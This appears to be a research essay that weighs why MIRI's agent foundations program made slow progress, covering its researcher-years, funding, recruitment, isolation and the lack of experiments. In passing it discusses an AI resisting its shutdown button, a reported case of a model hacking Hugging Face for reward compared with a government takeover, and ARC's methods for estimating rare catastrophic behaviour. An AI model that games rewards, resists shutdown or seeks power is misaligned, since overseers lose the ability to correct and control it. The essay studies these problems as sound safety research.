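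| Value learning | Training examples can fit the wrong goal | The inner alignment problem explains one more way to end up with the wrong goal. No method reliably identifies the right one. | Open |

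## How much research effort was really spent?

MIRI's theorists put only about 50 researcher-years into agent foundations, roughly the time ten doctoral students spend on their degrees, and most of MIRI's best-known theorems date from before it became rich. Its record therefore doesn't show that two decades of well-funded research failed to solve alignment, although its 2025 fundraising appeal suggests that MIRI had concentrated on technical research since 2000.

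### The years before 2013

The wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists what the institute did in its early years. In 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, which it canceled in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote long design documents such as "Creating Friendly AI". In 2002 he also played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

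MIRI did some research before 2013, but Yudkowsky did most of it. Tax filings on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page show that the institute spent $645,000 in 2010, and that the only salaries it paid that year were $201,000 to its executives. Even if Yudkowsky had worked on theory full time from 2000 until MIRI's sustained research began in 2013, that would add only 13 researcher-years.

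### Counting the theorists

In late 2021 Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, or about 40 researcher-years. He counted only people whose work was public enough for outsiders to notice a lack of progress.

Staff announcements give a similar figure. MIRI (2014) announced in March that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares had joined. In the summer of 2015, MIRI told donors that it had managed the past year with a "three-person research team" and that two more researchers were about to start. In March 2017, it hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google. A version of MIRI's *Our Team* page from after Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023 lists five agent foundations researchers. MIRI's announcements leave gaps, so some years' figures in this table are interpolations.

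| Period | Theorists at any one time | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 1 | 1 |
| 2014–2015 | 3, rising to 5 | 7 |
| 2016–2017 | About 6 | 12 |
| 2018 to mid-2024 | About 5 | 32 |
| Total | | 52 |

By the end of 2021 this count also reaches 40. The exact match is partly luck, because the count could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out research associates and most of the time that Soares and Yudkowsky spent on theory in later years, but it treats everyone on the research staff as a full-time theorist. In 2015 Soares wanted a larger team partly to give researchers longer stretches of uninterrupted work between workshops, conferences and recruiting, and from 2016 the staff planned to spend about half their time on machine learning.

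A 2025 dataset on the growth of AI safety lists MIRI as an agent foundations group with 10 full-time staff that ran from 2000 to 2024. Multiplying these figures gives 240 researcher-years, which is nearly five times too many because MIRI had far fewer than 10 theorists for most of that period. The dataset is more useful for comparing groups in a single year. It counted about 620 people doing technical AI safety research in 2025, eight of them at groups devoted to agent foundations.

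### The undisclosed projects and other groups

A more generous count would include MIRI's undisclosed research. According to MIRI (2019), the research team grew from about 11 people at the end of 2017 to 20 in February 2020, with three of the nine recruits joining in 2018. That amounts to about 49 researcher-years from 2018 to 2020. Subtracting five theorists a year leaves about 34 researcher-years, most of which probably went into the undisclosed projects. This split is rough because some of the theorists also worked on those projects.

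The 2025 dataset lists three agent foundations groups outside MIRI:

- CORAL, Kosoy's group, has two people and dates from 2017.
- Dovetail has five people and dates from 2022.
- Orthogonal has one person and dates from 2023.

If each had always been its present size, they would have put in about 41 researcher-years by the end of 2025. This estimate is probably too high, for the same reason the dataset's figure for MIRI is.

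Many others worked alone, in pairs or as occasional co-authors. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* guesses that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time people study natural abstractions, the topic of Wentworth and Lorell's work, and another 1 to 10 study how agents can trust their successors. It gives no figure for agent foundations as a whole. Allowing 20 to 25 researcher-years for all these people brings the total to about 150. This is close to an upper limit, since it includes programmers building software and newcomers who had only just begun.

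### When the money came

The tax filings show that MIRI spent about $50 million from 2013 to 2024, most of it late.

| Period | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | $5.1 million | 10% |
| 2017–2020 | $19.5 million | 39% |
| 2021–2024 | $25.5 million | 51% |

The work on FairBot, reflective oracles and logical induction all dates from the first period, when MIRI spent a tenth of the money. In 2015 it spent $1.65 million in total, including management and outreach, and paid Soares, its executive director, $66,250. MIRI (2018) later told donors, when explaining why it was raising salaries, that some staff had asked for low ones to keep costs down.

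Even then, money was not the main limit on hiring. In its 2015 appeal, MIRI said $500,000 would let it expand to ten core researchers within a year. It raised about $632,000, but more than two years later it had only about 11 research staff, including its first engineers. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) reports that the institute spent less than planned that year because more researchers had left than it expected. MIRI may have found few suitable people partly because of how it selected researchers.

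MIRI's income peaked at $25.6 million in 2021, mostly from large cryptocurrency donations, and it ended that year with $29.6 million in net assets. By then its leaders had given up on their main project and were less sure than before how to use the money.

MIRI has not published separate budgets for its disclosed and undisclosed work, but the growth in its spending gives a rough idea of what the undisclosed work cost. MIRI spent $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020, about $11 million more than the $6.4 million it would have spent at its 2017 rate of $2.1 million a year. The extra money paid for an expansion that was mainly for the undisclosed research. In 2019, for example, MIRI paid Edward Kmett about $429,000, nearly three times Yudkowsky's salary. The extra money also covered recruiting workshops, about $300,000 for a new office in 2018, and some of what MIRI spent on relocating staff during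 the pandemic, so the undisclosed research itself cost less than $11 million.

Assuming the same $2.1 million a year after 2016, the theory program would have cost about $21 million by mid-2024, including its offices and managers. That is enough to fund five theorists comfortably, but not a whole research field.

### What the failure rules out

Suppose someone knows only that alignment needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years of theoretical work. One way to express this uncertainty is to spread belief evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that the answer is equally likely to lie between 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000.

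If N researcher-years have passed without success, the share of the range they rule out is

log(N ÷ 10) ÷ log(10,000 ÷ 10).

This is 0.60 ÷ 3, or 20%, for 40 researcher-years and 1.18 ÷ 3, or 39%, for 150. Even with the generous count, more than half of the original range remains.

The failure also raises the amount of work one should expect to remain. Before anyone starts, there is an even chance that 316 researcher-years will be enough. After 40 researcher-years without success, the total needed for an even chance doubles to about 632. Five theorists would take more than a century to do the rest, but 100 would take about six years if they were as productive as the first few.

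These percentages depend heavily on the range someone starts with:

| Effort needed, in researcher-years | Ruled out by 40 | Ruled out by 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 10 to 10,000 | 20% | 39% |
| 10 to 1,000,000 | 12% | 24% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 40% | 54% |

The last row shows that MIRI's record counts most against the view that a brilliant person might solve the problem in a year or two. It gives little new information to anyone who expected the problem to take a large field several decades.

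The same method can test the claim that nobody now alive could solve alignment, however long they worked. Suppose someone gives this claim a 25% chance beforehand, and otherwise believes in the range from 10 to 10,000. If the claim is true, failure is certain. If it is false, there is still an 80% chance that 40 researcher-years will not be enough. After the failure, the probability of the claim should rise to

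0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80) = 29%.

With 150 researcher-years, the probability that alignment is beyond present-day humans rises to 35%. Someone who began at 50% should move to 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate of researcher-years. MIRI's record is therefore evidence for this view, but too weak to persuade anyone who did not already think it fairly likely.

One objection is that MIRI's theorists were unusually able, so a year of their work should count for more. If each of their years were worth five of an ordinary researcher's, the 40 years would count as 200 and rule out 43% of the range. The evidence would then be stronger but still far from decisive. The factor of five is a guess, and the 2016 reviewers would probably have chosen a smaller one.

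### Allowing for partial success

The calculation so far is too harsh because it treats the work as fruitless. Of the six problems on the 2014 agenda, the theorists and their successors have largely solved one and partly solved two. If a partial solution counts as half, they have completed about a third of the agenda. If that third took 50 researcher-years, the whole agenda would take 150 at the same rate.

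This estimate is probably too optimistic. The remaining problems may be the hardest ones, and people outside MIRI contributed to the partial solutions. Solving all six would also leave much of alignment unsolved. If the agenda is only a tenth of the work required, alignment would take 1,500 researcher-years in total at the same rate.

Both estimates fall well inside the range from 10 to 10,000, and both are more hopeful than the estimate that treats the work as a complete failure. If alignment needed 10,000 researcher-years, we would expect 50 of them to achieve almost nothing visible. Logical induction is some evidence against needing that many, if it really is part of the eventual solution. For someone who thinks it is irrelevant to alignment, the harsher calculation still applies.

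### Was MIRI aiming at the right target?

An estimate of the research effort on a problem should include only the researcher-years spent on that problem. John Wentworth and Garrabrant discussed this publicly in late 2021, and Garrabrant gave his estimate of four researchers in that exchange.

Wentworth, who put his chance of solving alignment in time at better than even, wanted a theory of agents in general, one that would apply to bacteria, cats, markets and neural networks as well as to future AI. He thought MIRI had mostly asked slightly different questions, about how to design an AI with particular guarantees. His example was the problem of agents that build copies of themselves. Someone studying agents in general would see this as a basic model of evolution, and could let the copies vary a little and compare the results with real organisms. MIRI instead studied proof systems that prove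 things about other proof systems, which are not a natural way to model an organism like a bacterium.

Garrabrant replied that MIRI had been studying agents in general all along. He divided its work into three periods, led in turn by Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and himself. The people changed almost completely between periods, yet each group ended up studying much the same subject, which he took as a sign that the subject is a natural one. He said the researchers used proof-based agents because they could prove things about them. A group that cared only about one kind of AI would have rejected such agents as too unlike real systems.

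Wentworth accepted that a general theory had been in the background but said it had rarely determined what MIRI worked on next. He thought the logical induction criterion might well belong to such a theory, though it was mainly used for problems about agents that reason about themselves. He therefore did not think MIRI's slow progress was strong evidence that the field is hard. His own work had gone quickly once he aimed directly at the general theory.

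Garrabrant then suggested that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's own program for half as long. Garrabrant added that this was not a large update, because the team had been so small, and Wentworth agreed. Half of 40 researcher-years is 20, which rules out only 10% of the range from 10 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale.

The discount is reasonable but easy to abuse, because anyone with a new approach can say that earlier researchers were aiming at something else, and so learn nothing from their failure. Garrabrant's rule prevents this by requiring the newcomer to accept at least part of the record. Wentworth forecast that research on agency would have settled questions and methods within about five years, which would be around now. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved their theorems about natural latents, but the field still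 has no such shared methods, so his own program now also has some slow years to count.

### More people or more years

Counting researcher-years assumes that ten people working for one year can do as much as one person working for ten. That conflicts with Soares's view that deconfusion has to happen in sequence. In 2019 MIRI told donors that years can pass between sizeable results in research like its own, though sometimes many results then follow quickly.

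Suppose five people would need 50 years to finish a theory, and half of that time goes to steps that must be done in order. A team ten times larger could cut the other half from 25 years to 2.5, but the whole job would still take 27.5 years. If nine-tenths of the time went to steps that must be done in order, the larger team would save less than five years.

Different people could work on the two halves of logical induction at the same time, but nobody could combine them until both existed. A second team might have reached one half sooner, but it could hardly have skipped either.

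MIRI's plans fit a mixed view better than a strictly sequential one. In 2015 it said a larger team would make progress "much more rapidly", and that with $6 million it would start a second team to work on alignment from another angle. It later planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 research staff. After starting the 2017 projects, it dropped that limit and told donors that its use for extra money was roughly "linear in research personnel additions". It expected these projects to benefit much more from a larger team than its earlier work had. It continued to hire theorists only slowly.

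When MIRI expanded, it mostly added programmers and kept their results secret, so the expansion did not test whether more theorists would have helped. Nobody ever had 50 theorists work on the 2014 agenda at once, though the earlier, smaller team was productive, at least in number of papers. In 2014 it published five papers at four conferences, with help from outside collaborators.

If progress comes mostly in sequence, effort is better measured in calendar years, and the program lasted about eleven. Suppose the theory needs between 5 and 500 years of successive steps, with the probability again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Eleven years without success rule out 17% of that probability, about as much as the 40 researcher-years did. The team's small size would then do little to explain its slow progress, since a larger team would not have gone much faster. It would also be too early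 to give up on the theory, because eleven years is a short time for a new science, and many famous problems in mathematics have stayed open far longer.

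## Did recruitment and isolation hold the research back?

MIRI hired most of its theorists from people it already knew through its own workshops and the rationalist community. This brought in some very able researchers, but it kept the pool of candidates small and filled the team with people who shared many assumptions. It is less clear that this slowed progress on the theorems, because academics working on similar questions were not obviously faster.

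### How people reached MIRI

At first, MIRI recruited mainly through workshops on its open problems. MIRI reported at the time that Fallenstein had attended four of them before joining in March 2014. Soares attended one in December 2013 while he was a Google engineer, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterward. In a post quoted in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, he wrote that he had produced a dozen papers in the year before he took charge of the institute, half of them as primary author.

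The 2014 paper on FairBot shows how small the circle of researchers was. Of its six authors, Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, and the institute eventually offered research posts to four others: Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Mihály Bárász. The sixth, Paul Christiano, continued to collaborate with MIRI from outside.

Local groups were another way into the research. In Los Angeles, Garrabrant, Demski and a few friends began holding events modeled on MIRI's workshops. MIRI asked them not to use a name that suggested it was running the events, and proposed "MIRIx" instead. In May 2014 it offered to pay the expenses of similar groups anywhere, even if they were just friends reading papers together over snacks (MIRI 2014). One of its stated reasons was to find people to hire. It ended the program in 2024. Some groups had ties to universities. MIRI reported that Daniel Herrmann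 was starting one in Irvine, California, and he later wrote *Cartesian Frames* with Garrabrant.

In the summer of 2015, MIRI ran six workshops and its first Summer Fellows Program to ease what MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) called its "talent bottleneck". It ran the fellowship with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Garrabrant attended and joined MIRI that December. Soares called the three-week program a resounding success because it had led to hires, at least one of whom would not otherwise have joined. One participant had learned about new ideas but doubted that anyone had gained new skills, and thought that people making friends and becoming convinced of certain positions could explain the hires.

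According to one insider, most of CFAR's work from 2015 to 2018 did not serve MIRI, although it ran specific programs to steer promising people there.

These channels remained important after MIRI began its wider search for engineers. In 2018 it took on 30 summer fellows and six interns. MIRI (2018) said it generally hired agent foundations researchers from among people it had come to know through online forums, MIRIx groups, visits and the fellowship.

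### Who they were

The table lists ten of the researchers, based on MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) and the biographies MIRI later published.

| Researcher | Joined | Education | Earlier work or connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | 2014 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Vienna | Four MIRI workshops |
| Nate Soares | 2014 | Not listed | Software engineer at Google |
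| Patrick LaVictoire | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, Berkeley | Applied machine learning in industry |
| Jessica Taylor | 2015 | Master's in computer science, Stanford | Months of spare-time work with MIRI |
| Andrew Critch | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, Berkeley | Stock trader and co-founder of CFAR |
| Scott Garrabrant | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, UCLA | MIRIx and the summer fellowship |
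| Sam Eisenstat | 2017 | Pure mathematics, Waterloo | Automatic design of deep learning models at Google |
| Marcello Herreshoff | 2017 | Not listed | Google, and early work on the Löbian obstacle |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 2017 | Bachelor's in mathematics, Chicago | On leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley |
| Abram Demski | Signed on by 2016 | Doctoral study in computer science, Southern California | MIRIx |

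Three of the ten had finished doctorates when they joined, all in mathematics. Several had worked in technology companies, so the team had some experience with software. But few had spent years under an experienced research supervisor, and none came from a philosophy department, although philosophers had studied decision theory for decades.

Bárász had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He postponed his start from 2015 to 2016, and that October MIRI still described him as about to join. A delay like this makes a real difference to a team of five or six people.

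### What "research taste" required

MIRI wanted more than mathematical talent. In an online Q&A (MIRI, 2016), Taylor described the ideal researcher as someone who can take a thorny philosophical problem and turn part of it into mathematics. Soares added that this person should have a personal vision of how to solve the whole alignment problem, one that holds up under scrutiny.

These are sensible things to want from someone who will have to choose their own problems. However, the people who judged whether a candidate's vision held up already guided the institute with their own visions. A candidate who thought the program had picked the wrong questions could easily seem to have poor taste.

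In 2018, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI had previously needed recruits with an "extremely close fit" on research taste, which only a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician could offer. He relaxed this requirement for the new software projects, though recruits still had to be fairly close on taste.

MIRI's requirements for recruits became stricter again after its main project failed. In 2022 it said it was looking for people who could produce promising new ideas about alignment, whom it had found to be rare, and for leaders who could run a large project almost independently. These leaders would have to understand, without much help from Yudkowsky, what made one of his ideas hopeful. MIRI also promised to fund anyone whose ideas it thought had "a shred of hope", or to find them another funder. This did not widen the search much, because MIRI believed nearly everyone else working full time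 on alignment was relying on unrealistic assumptions.

### How a narrow search could slow the work

MIRI's recruiting methods could reach only people who had heard of MIRI and were willing to engage with it. The program found Garrabrant, its most successful theorist, through a LessWrong meetup where he met Demski. An equally able graduate student who lived in a city without a meetup, or who disliked LessWrong, would probably never have come to MIRI's attention.

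The same channels encouraged shared assumptions. The 2019 fellowship combined several days of research with CFAR's teaching and an introduction to the "MIRI perspective on AI safety", according to CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. Soares told potential applicants that many people first find MIRI's outlook silly or wrong, then come to agree after months or years of exposure. That could happen because the outlook is right, or because the doubters left and the rest gradually absorbed their colleagues' views. Soares acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have been fooled by "false-but-compelling ideas".

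Few outsiders were in a position to correct such a group. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that some AI researchers avoided the subject of alignment for fear of being associated with MIRI. In 2016, Soares blamed himself for wasting a lot of time with Open Philanthropy by overestimating how many concepts they shared. Two years later, he cited similar misunderstandings among readers as a reason to spend less effort on explaining the research. That saved time, but it also made outsiders less likely to understand the work well enough to find a mistake.

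Even the outsiders who understood MIRI often had ties to it. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, hosted a MIRIx workshop on the technical agenda for AI safety. FHI listed Christiano, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead among the attendees, and all three later took part in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review.

MIRI also had too few people to train newcomers. A mathematician involved in the 2015 fellowship said it had produced several more people worth hiring, but MIRI lacked the money and staff to take them on. After doubling its research team that year, MIRI planned to pause active recruitment of researchers for six months. MIRI never built a system comparable to a university department, where each professor can supervise several students and some of those students become supervisors themselves.

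MIRI's contact with machine learning was patchy. In 2016 half the team was due to work on the machine learning agenda, and MIRI (2016) published talks from a summer colloquium whose speakers included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. But Taylor, who led that agenda, left in 2017, and a group this small could lose much of its connection to another field when one person resigned.

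### Isolation inside the institute

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor wrote that many of MIRI's researchers were working on secret projects by 2017, and that managers told staff not to ask one another what they were working on. Researchers were instead supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also recalled colleagues saying that much of MIRI's advantage came from "actually trying" when others were not. She thought beliefs like this make a group more insular and less inclined to learn from other sources.

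The discovery of logical induction depended on Taylor proposing a technique from reflective oracles, which suggests that such a rule could hold research back. Under the later rule, an executive would have had to notice that a technique for modeling other agents might help with betting on arithmetic.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood on some claims. His example was a hypothetical plan for using advanced AI, not the rule against asking about projects. He had mentioned the plan as an illustration, and she had presented it as something closer to a commitment. Taylor also said she did some of her best research at MIRI and had no reason to think Google or a university would have been better for her intellectually.

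Her complaint that insular groups learn too little from others is only partly true of the mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues built on published work about betting markets, and Fallenstein used an established proof checker. The theorists seem to have been better at borrowing tools from other fields than at getting people in those fields to examine their work.

### Was there anywhere else to do it?

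MIRI's defenders reply that a conventional career would have prevented the work. In the 2016 question session, Benson-Tilsen said that one of MIRI's main contributions was research that academia and industry would not produce by default, and that MIRI would matter much less if they began doing it. A young academic needs publications that referees recognize, and someone who spent two years trying and failing to define good reasoning about unproved statements might have had nothing to show a hiring committee.

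This argument was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Kosoy is doing related research for a doctorate, and Carnegie Mellon has hosted a conference on agent foundations. Even in 2014 the barrier was only partial, since Berkeley had a doctoral program in logic, which Benson-Tilsen left for MIRI. But universities lacked a place where several people could work on the whole agenda together.

A second defense of isolation is that new ideas need protection from people who would judge them too early. Garrabrant and Demski worked on logical uncertainty for more than a year with almost no one else on the problem, and they eventually succeeded. But they could rely on each other's criticism and on precise tests. Decision theory had no such tests, so their success is weaker evidence that isolation was harmless there.

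A third defense is Garrabrant's argument that the staff changed almost completely between the program's three periods, yet each group arrived at the same subject. Yudkowsky's period ran from 2001 to 2013, Fallenstein's ran from 2014 to 2016, and Garrabrant's began in 2017. The emphasis moved from agents that reason about themselves to agents embedded in their worlds, and then to abstraction, or how a small mind can represent a large world. If the later groups did not simply inherit the subject, MIRI's recruiting did not determine what its researchers found interesting.

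The periods were less independent than this suggests. Yudkowsky stayed throughout, and MIRI's *Team* page still listed Fallenstein as a researcher in 2026. Most recruits had spent months on MIRI's existing problems before they joined. Garrabrant said he began *Embedded Agency* by taking the work of Fallenstein's period and trying to explain why anyone should care about it. That is a good way to find the common theme in a body of research, but it isn't evidence that a new group would have found the theme without being told.

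Researchers outside MIRI provide better evidence. In 2012, two years before the agenda, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, working in the tradition of AIXI, described an agent whose own program runs as part of its environment. So the question of embedded agents seems to arise naturally, at least for people who take idealized agents seriously.

### Did academics go faster?

If isolation was the main obstacle, academics with students, referees and rivals should have made faster progress than MIRI on similar questions. Four comparisons are possible, though none is fair.

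**Logical uncertainty.** In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage asked how probability theory should treat a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. That year the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules for people who have not worked out everything their beliefs imply. In 2004 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed applying the rules of probability only to the limited set of sentences a person can handle. None of them gave a computable method with guarantees like those of logical induction, which Garrabrant and his colleagues found in under three years. Garrabrant's group had newer tools, and few philosophers had worked on the problem full time, but the isolated group was clearly faster on this question.

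Since the 1980s, economists and game theorists had studied programs that read each other's code, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that such programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes. His programs needed matching source code, which FairBot did not.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, who was not on MIRI's staff, published a simpler solution. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it. This method doesn't need a search for proofs or Löb's theorem. MIRI's researchers may have missed it because they were so interested in logic, an oversight one would expect from a group with a shared taste.

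**Idealized agents.** Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and built a school of doctoral students and collaborators around it. Its members criticized the theory's foundations themselves. In 2015 Hutter and his student Jan Leike showed that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. With a badly chosen language, AIXI can become so sure that any experiment will end in disaster that it never tries one. A year later Leike worked with Taylor and Fallenstein on the game theory problem about players' beliefs, combining MIRI's oracles with his own field's knowledge of learning. But Hutter's school has not produced a complete theory of embedded agents either. Twenty-five years after AIXI was introduced, Wyeth and Hutter were still working out exactly how the existing theory fails.

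A different outlook helped with the shutdown button. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley studied a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10. The robot expects zero if it acts at once and gets zero if it switches itself off. If it leaves the decision to an owner who knows which value is true, it gets 10 half the time and zero otherwise, for an average of 5. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working, which MIRI's utility indifference had failed to provide.

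Ryan Carey, then at MIRI, showed in reply that a robot with mistaken beliefs about human preferences might become confident too soon and ignore the switch. The Berkeley result does not meet all of MIRI's requirements, but it gave the problem a new approach within about two years. Researchers rarely had this kind of exchange about MIRI's other problems.

The academics were slower on logical uncertainty, found the Berkeley approach to shutdown that MIRI had missed, and got stuck in much the same place on embedded agents. This makes it hard to blame isolation for most of the unsolved agenda, though isolation probably deprived the program of some simpler solutions and useful critics. Three of the works that academics received best each had a co-author from an established field: Ramana Kumar on proof checking, Leike on players' beliefs, and Ben Levinstein on functional decision theory. Those co-authors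 knew how to write for their colleagues, which could explain the good reception even if collaboration didn't improve the ideas. Still, these works suggest that MIRI could have had more outside scrutiny without giving up its questions.

If MIRI had been holding its researchers back, they should have sped up after leaving. Kosoy has published several results in quick succession since moving into academia, but on narrower problems than those of 2014. Demski, who blamed secrecy for slowing the research, is still studying trust between agents and has not yet solved the problem. Only two and a half years have passed since the team left, about as long as Garrabrant needed to find logical induction.

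## Was the missing ingredient contact with experiments?

Agent foundations researchers could rarely test whether their theories described real agents. This probably slowed them down, but it can't explain why they failed to solve problems like the shutdown button, where they could already tell a good answer from a bad one. Theorists who study neural networks have recently made faster progress after choosing measurable goals, though on a narrower set of questions.

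### Three kinds of feedback

A theorist can get feedback from three sources:

- A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions.
- An application shows that a theory is useful.
- An experiment shows whether a theory describes something real.

For example, the proof that two FairBots cooperate is correct. But it doesn't show whether capable AI systems that could read each other's code would reason this way, or whether the result would help the people who build them. Someone would have to observe such systems to answer the first question.

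Agent foundations researchers worked mainly with proofs. MIRI also wrote software, but did not use it to test its theories on other developers' AI systems. The main exception is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which led to experiments on trained networks.

If a definition of "agent" leaves out something that matters in real systems, theorists can go on proving correct theorems about it for years, because a proof can't show that the definition was badly chosen.

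### Altair's case for doing without experiments

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, who does this kind of research, argued that experiments would not help. Altair reads mathematics, thinks, and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt that the next step was to run an experiment.

One reason is that the agents in question do not exist yet. Altair thinks powerful agents would be deadly by default, so nobody should build one just to observe it. Altair also thinks current AI models don't show the behavior that needs explaining.

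The other reason is that people already have the relevant facts. A chemist can't work out the theory of matter from everyday observation, because too many different laws would fit. But people know the laws that govern AI systems, which are the mathematics of computation and the training algorithms. They want to know what follows from those laws, such as what fraction of AI systems would come to seek power whatever their goals. Altair believes that decades of living among agents, together with long conversations with other researchers, provide enough information about the real world.

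However, an experiment can be the quickest way to find out what known laws imply. Physicists have had the equations of fluid flow since the 1840s, but aircraft designers still use wind tunnels. Similarly, in the program's own example of logical uncertainty, someone has the full blueprint of a Rube Goldberg machine but doesn't know where the ball will come out. Dropping the ball in may be the fastest way to learn.

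### What the critics would test

One critic replied to Altair that researchers already have two kinds of agent to study. Humans are generally intelligent, and language models are somewhat agentic and very cheap to test. The critic asked why anyone should rely on a theory of agency for the first powerful AI systems if it makes no predictions about either. The critic added that researchers lack important knowledge about how far real systems behave like agents at all. People, for example, pursue goals consistently only in some ways.

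Altair's claim that current models don't show the relevant behavior is also open to dispute. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) sees no conceptually surprising step between a model that tries to get a reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one that would try to take over the US government. If he is right, researchers can already study a weak form of the behavior they fear.

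In the replies, Altair explained that "experiments" meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality. Altair worries constantly about whether the assumptions are realistic, and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems. After a little over three years, Altair had no such theory to test. Lacking a theory to test is a fair defense of one person's early work, but a less convincing one for a field that has been proving theorems since 2013.

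The critic also attacked the hope that elegant mathematics will turn out to describe the world, arguing that people remember the pure mathematics that later found a use and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The theory of computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. A defender answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that first-principles thinking has produced a very large share of scientific progress, from Galileo's ideas about motion to Turing machines. The critic replied that scientists kept those ideas because they held up against later observations. A failed experiment at least gives researchers a reason to drop an idea, but someone who can't think of a relevant experiment may never learn that a theory is unsuitable.

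Another commenter thought string theory was a closer parallel than computer science. String theorists study energies far higher than any particle accelerator can reach, and agent theorists reason about agents far more intelligent than any that exist. The commenter argued that researchers in both fields use real particles or real people mainly as something to fit their theories to. Altair said the goal was to understand agency in general, not only idealized superintelligence. The commenter accepted this but asked to see a testable prediction.

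One researcher in the discussion had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at imitating Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and a test apparently confirmed this. The researcher called the connection to theory "very loose", so the result is weak support for agent foundations, but it shows that people can test some of the program's ideas on ordinary models.

The comparison with string theory fits the program's past better than its future. Physicists have no prospect of building an accelerator that reaches the energies needed to test string theory directly, but AI developers build more capable agents every year.

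### What Einstein, Shannon and Turing already knew

The famous theories that Altair's defenders cite came before the experiments that confirmed them, but the theorists could draw on a great deal of earlier data or experience.

Einstein, the usual example of confidence without evidence, had a demanding test for general relativity before the 1919 eclipse measurements. He reportedly said that if those measurements had contradicted the theory, he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Astronomers had already known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. An early version of Einstein's theory gave only 18 in 1913, and the final version gave 43 in November 1915. He could find out that a draft was wrong by checking it against old observations, without a new experiment. Agent theorists have no similar collection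 of precise measurements that a correct theory must reproduce.

Claude Shannon had all three kinds of feedback for his theory of information, which he published in 1948 while working at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had analyzed the capacity of telegraph and telephone lines there in the 1920s. Shannon used tables of letter frequencies to estimate how predictable English is. He proved that a noisy line has a maximum rate at which people can send messages almost without errors, and engineers could then measure how close their codes came to it.

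Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation is the best case for Altair. Altair described Turing as experienced with computers and trying to build better ones, but a commenter who had read Andrew Hodges's biography recalled that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that could decide whether any logical statement is provable. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing worked out his machine without experiments, by considering what such a person does with pencil and paper.

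But Turing did have a kind of evidence. People agree almost perfectly about whether a step in a calculation is routine, so their intuitions were reliable data. Alonzo Church had also defined computation in a very different way, and Turing proved the two definitions equivalent. Agent theorists have had some agreement of this kind, as when natural latents and condensation turned out to fit together. But their intuitions about agents are much less reliable. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person would take the box with the bomb in it.

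Altair also mentions cosmologists, who can't experiment on the universe, and nuclear physicists, whose first reactions mostly worked as planned. But cosmologists can observe the universe with telescopes, and the physicists who built the first reactor in 1942 had measured neutrons in a series of smaller piles. Nuclear theory was less reliable where physicists lacked data. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, because its designers had not realized how one form of lithium would react.

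### A theory program with a score

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a useful comparison because its head, Paul Christiano, co-wrote the papers on FairBot and reflective oracles. ARC's staff are also mostly theorists, but they study neural networks.

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system will do something catastrophic. Running the system on random inputs and counting the catastrophes fails when they are rare. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman (2025) imagines a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. All three will hold about once in 10¹⁸ runs, which is far too rare to find by sampling. But someone who understood the system well enough to identify the three conditions could use millions of runs to estimate each condition's probability separately, then multiply the three.

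In 2025 ARC set itself the specific goal of outperforming random sampling. Its researchers conjecture that, for any type of network, a method that reasons from the network's structure can at least match sampling in the same computing time. The method must not assume that unchecked inputs will behave like checked ones. Neyman wrote that ARC's progress that year was the fastest since at least 2022, and credited this mostly to the more concrete goal.

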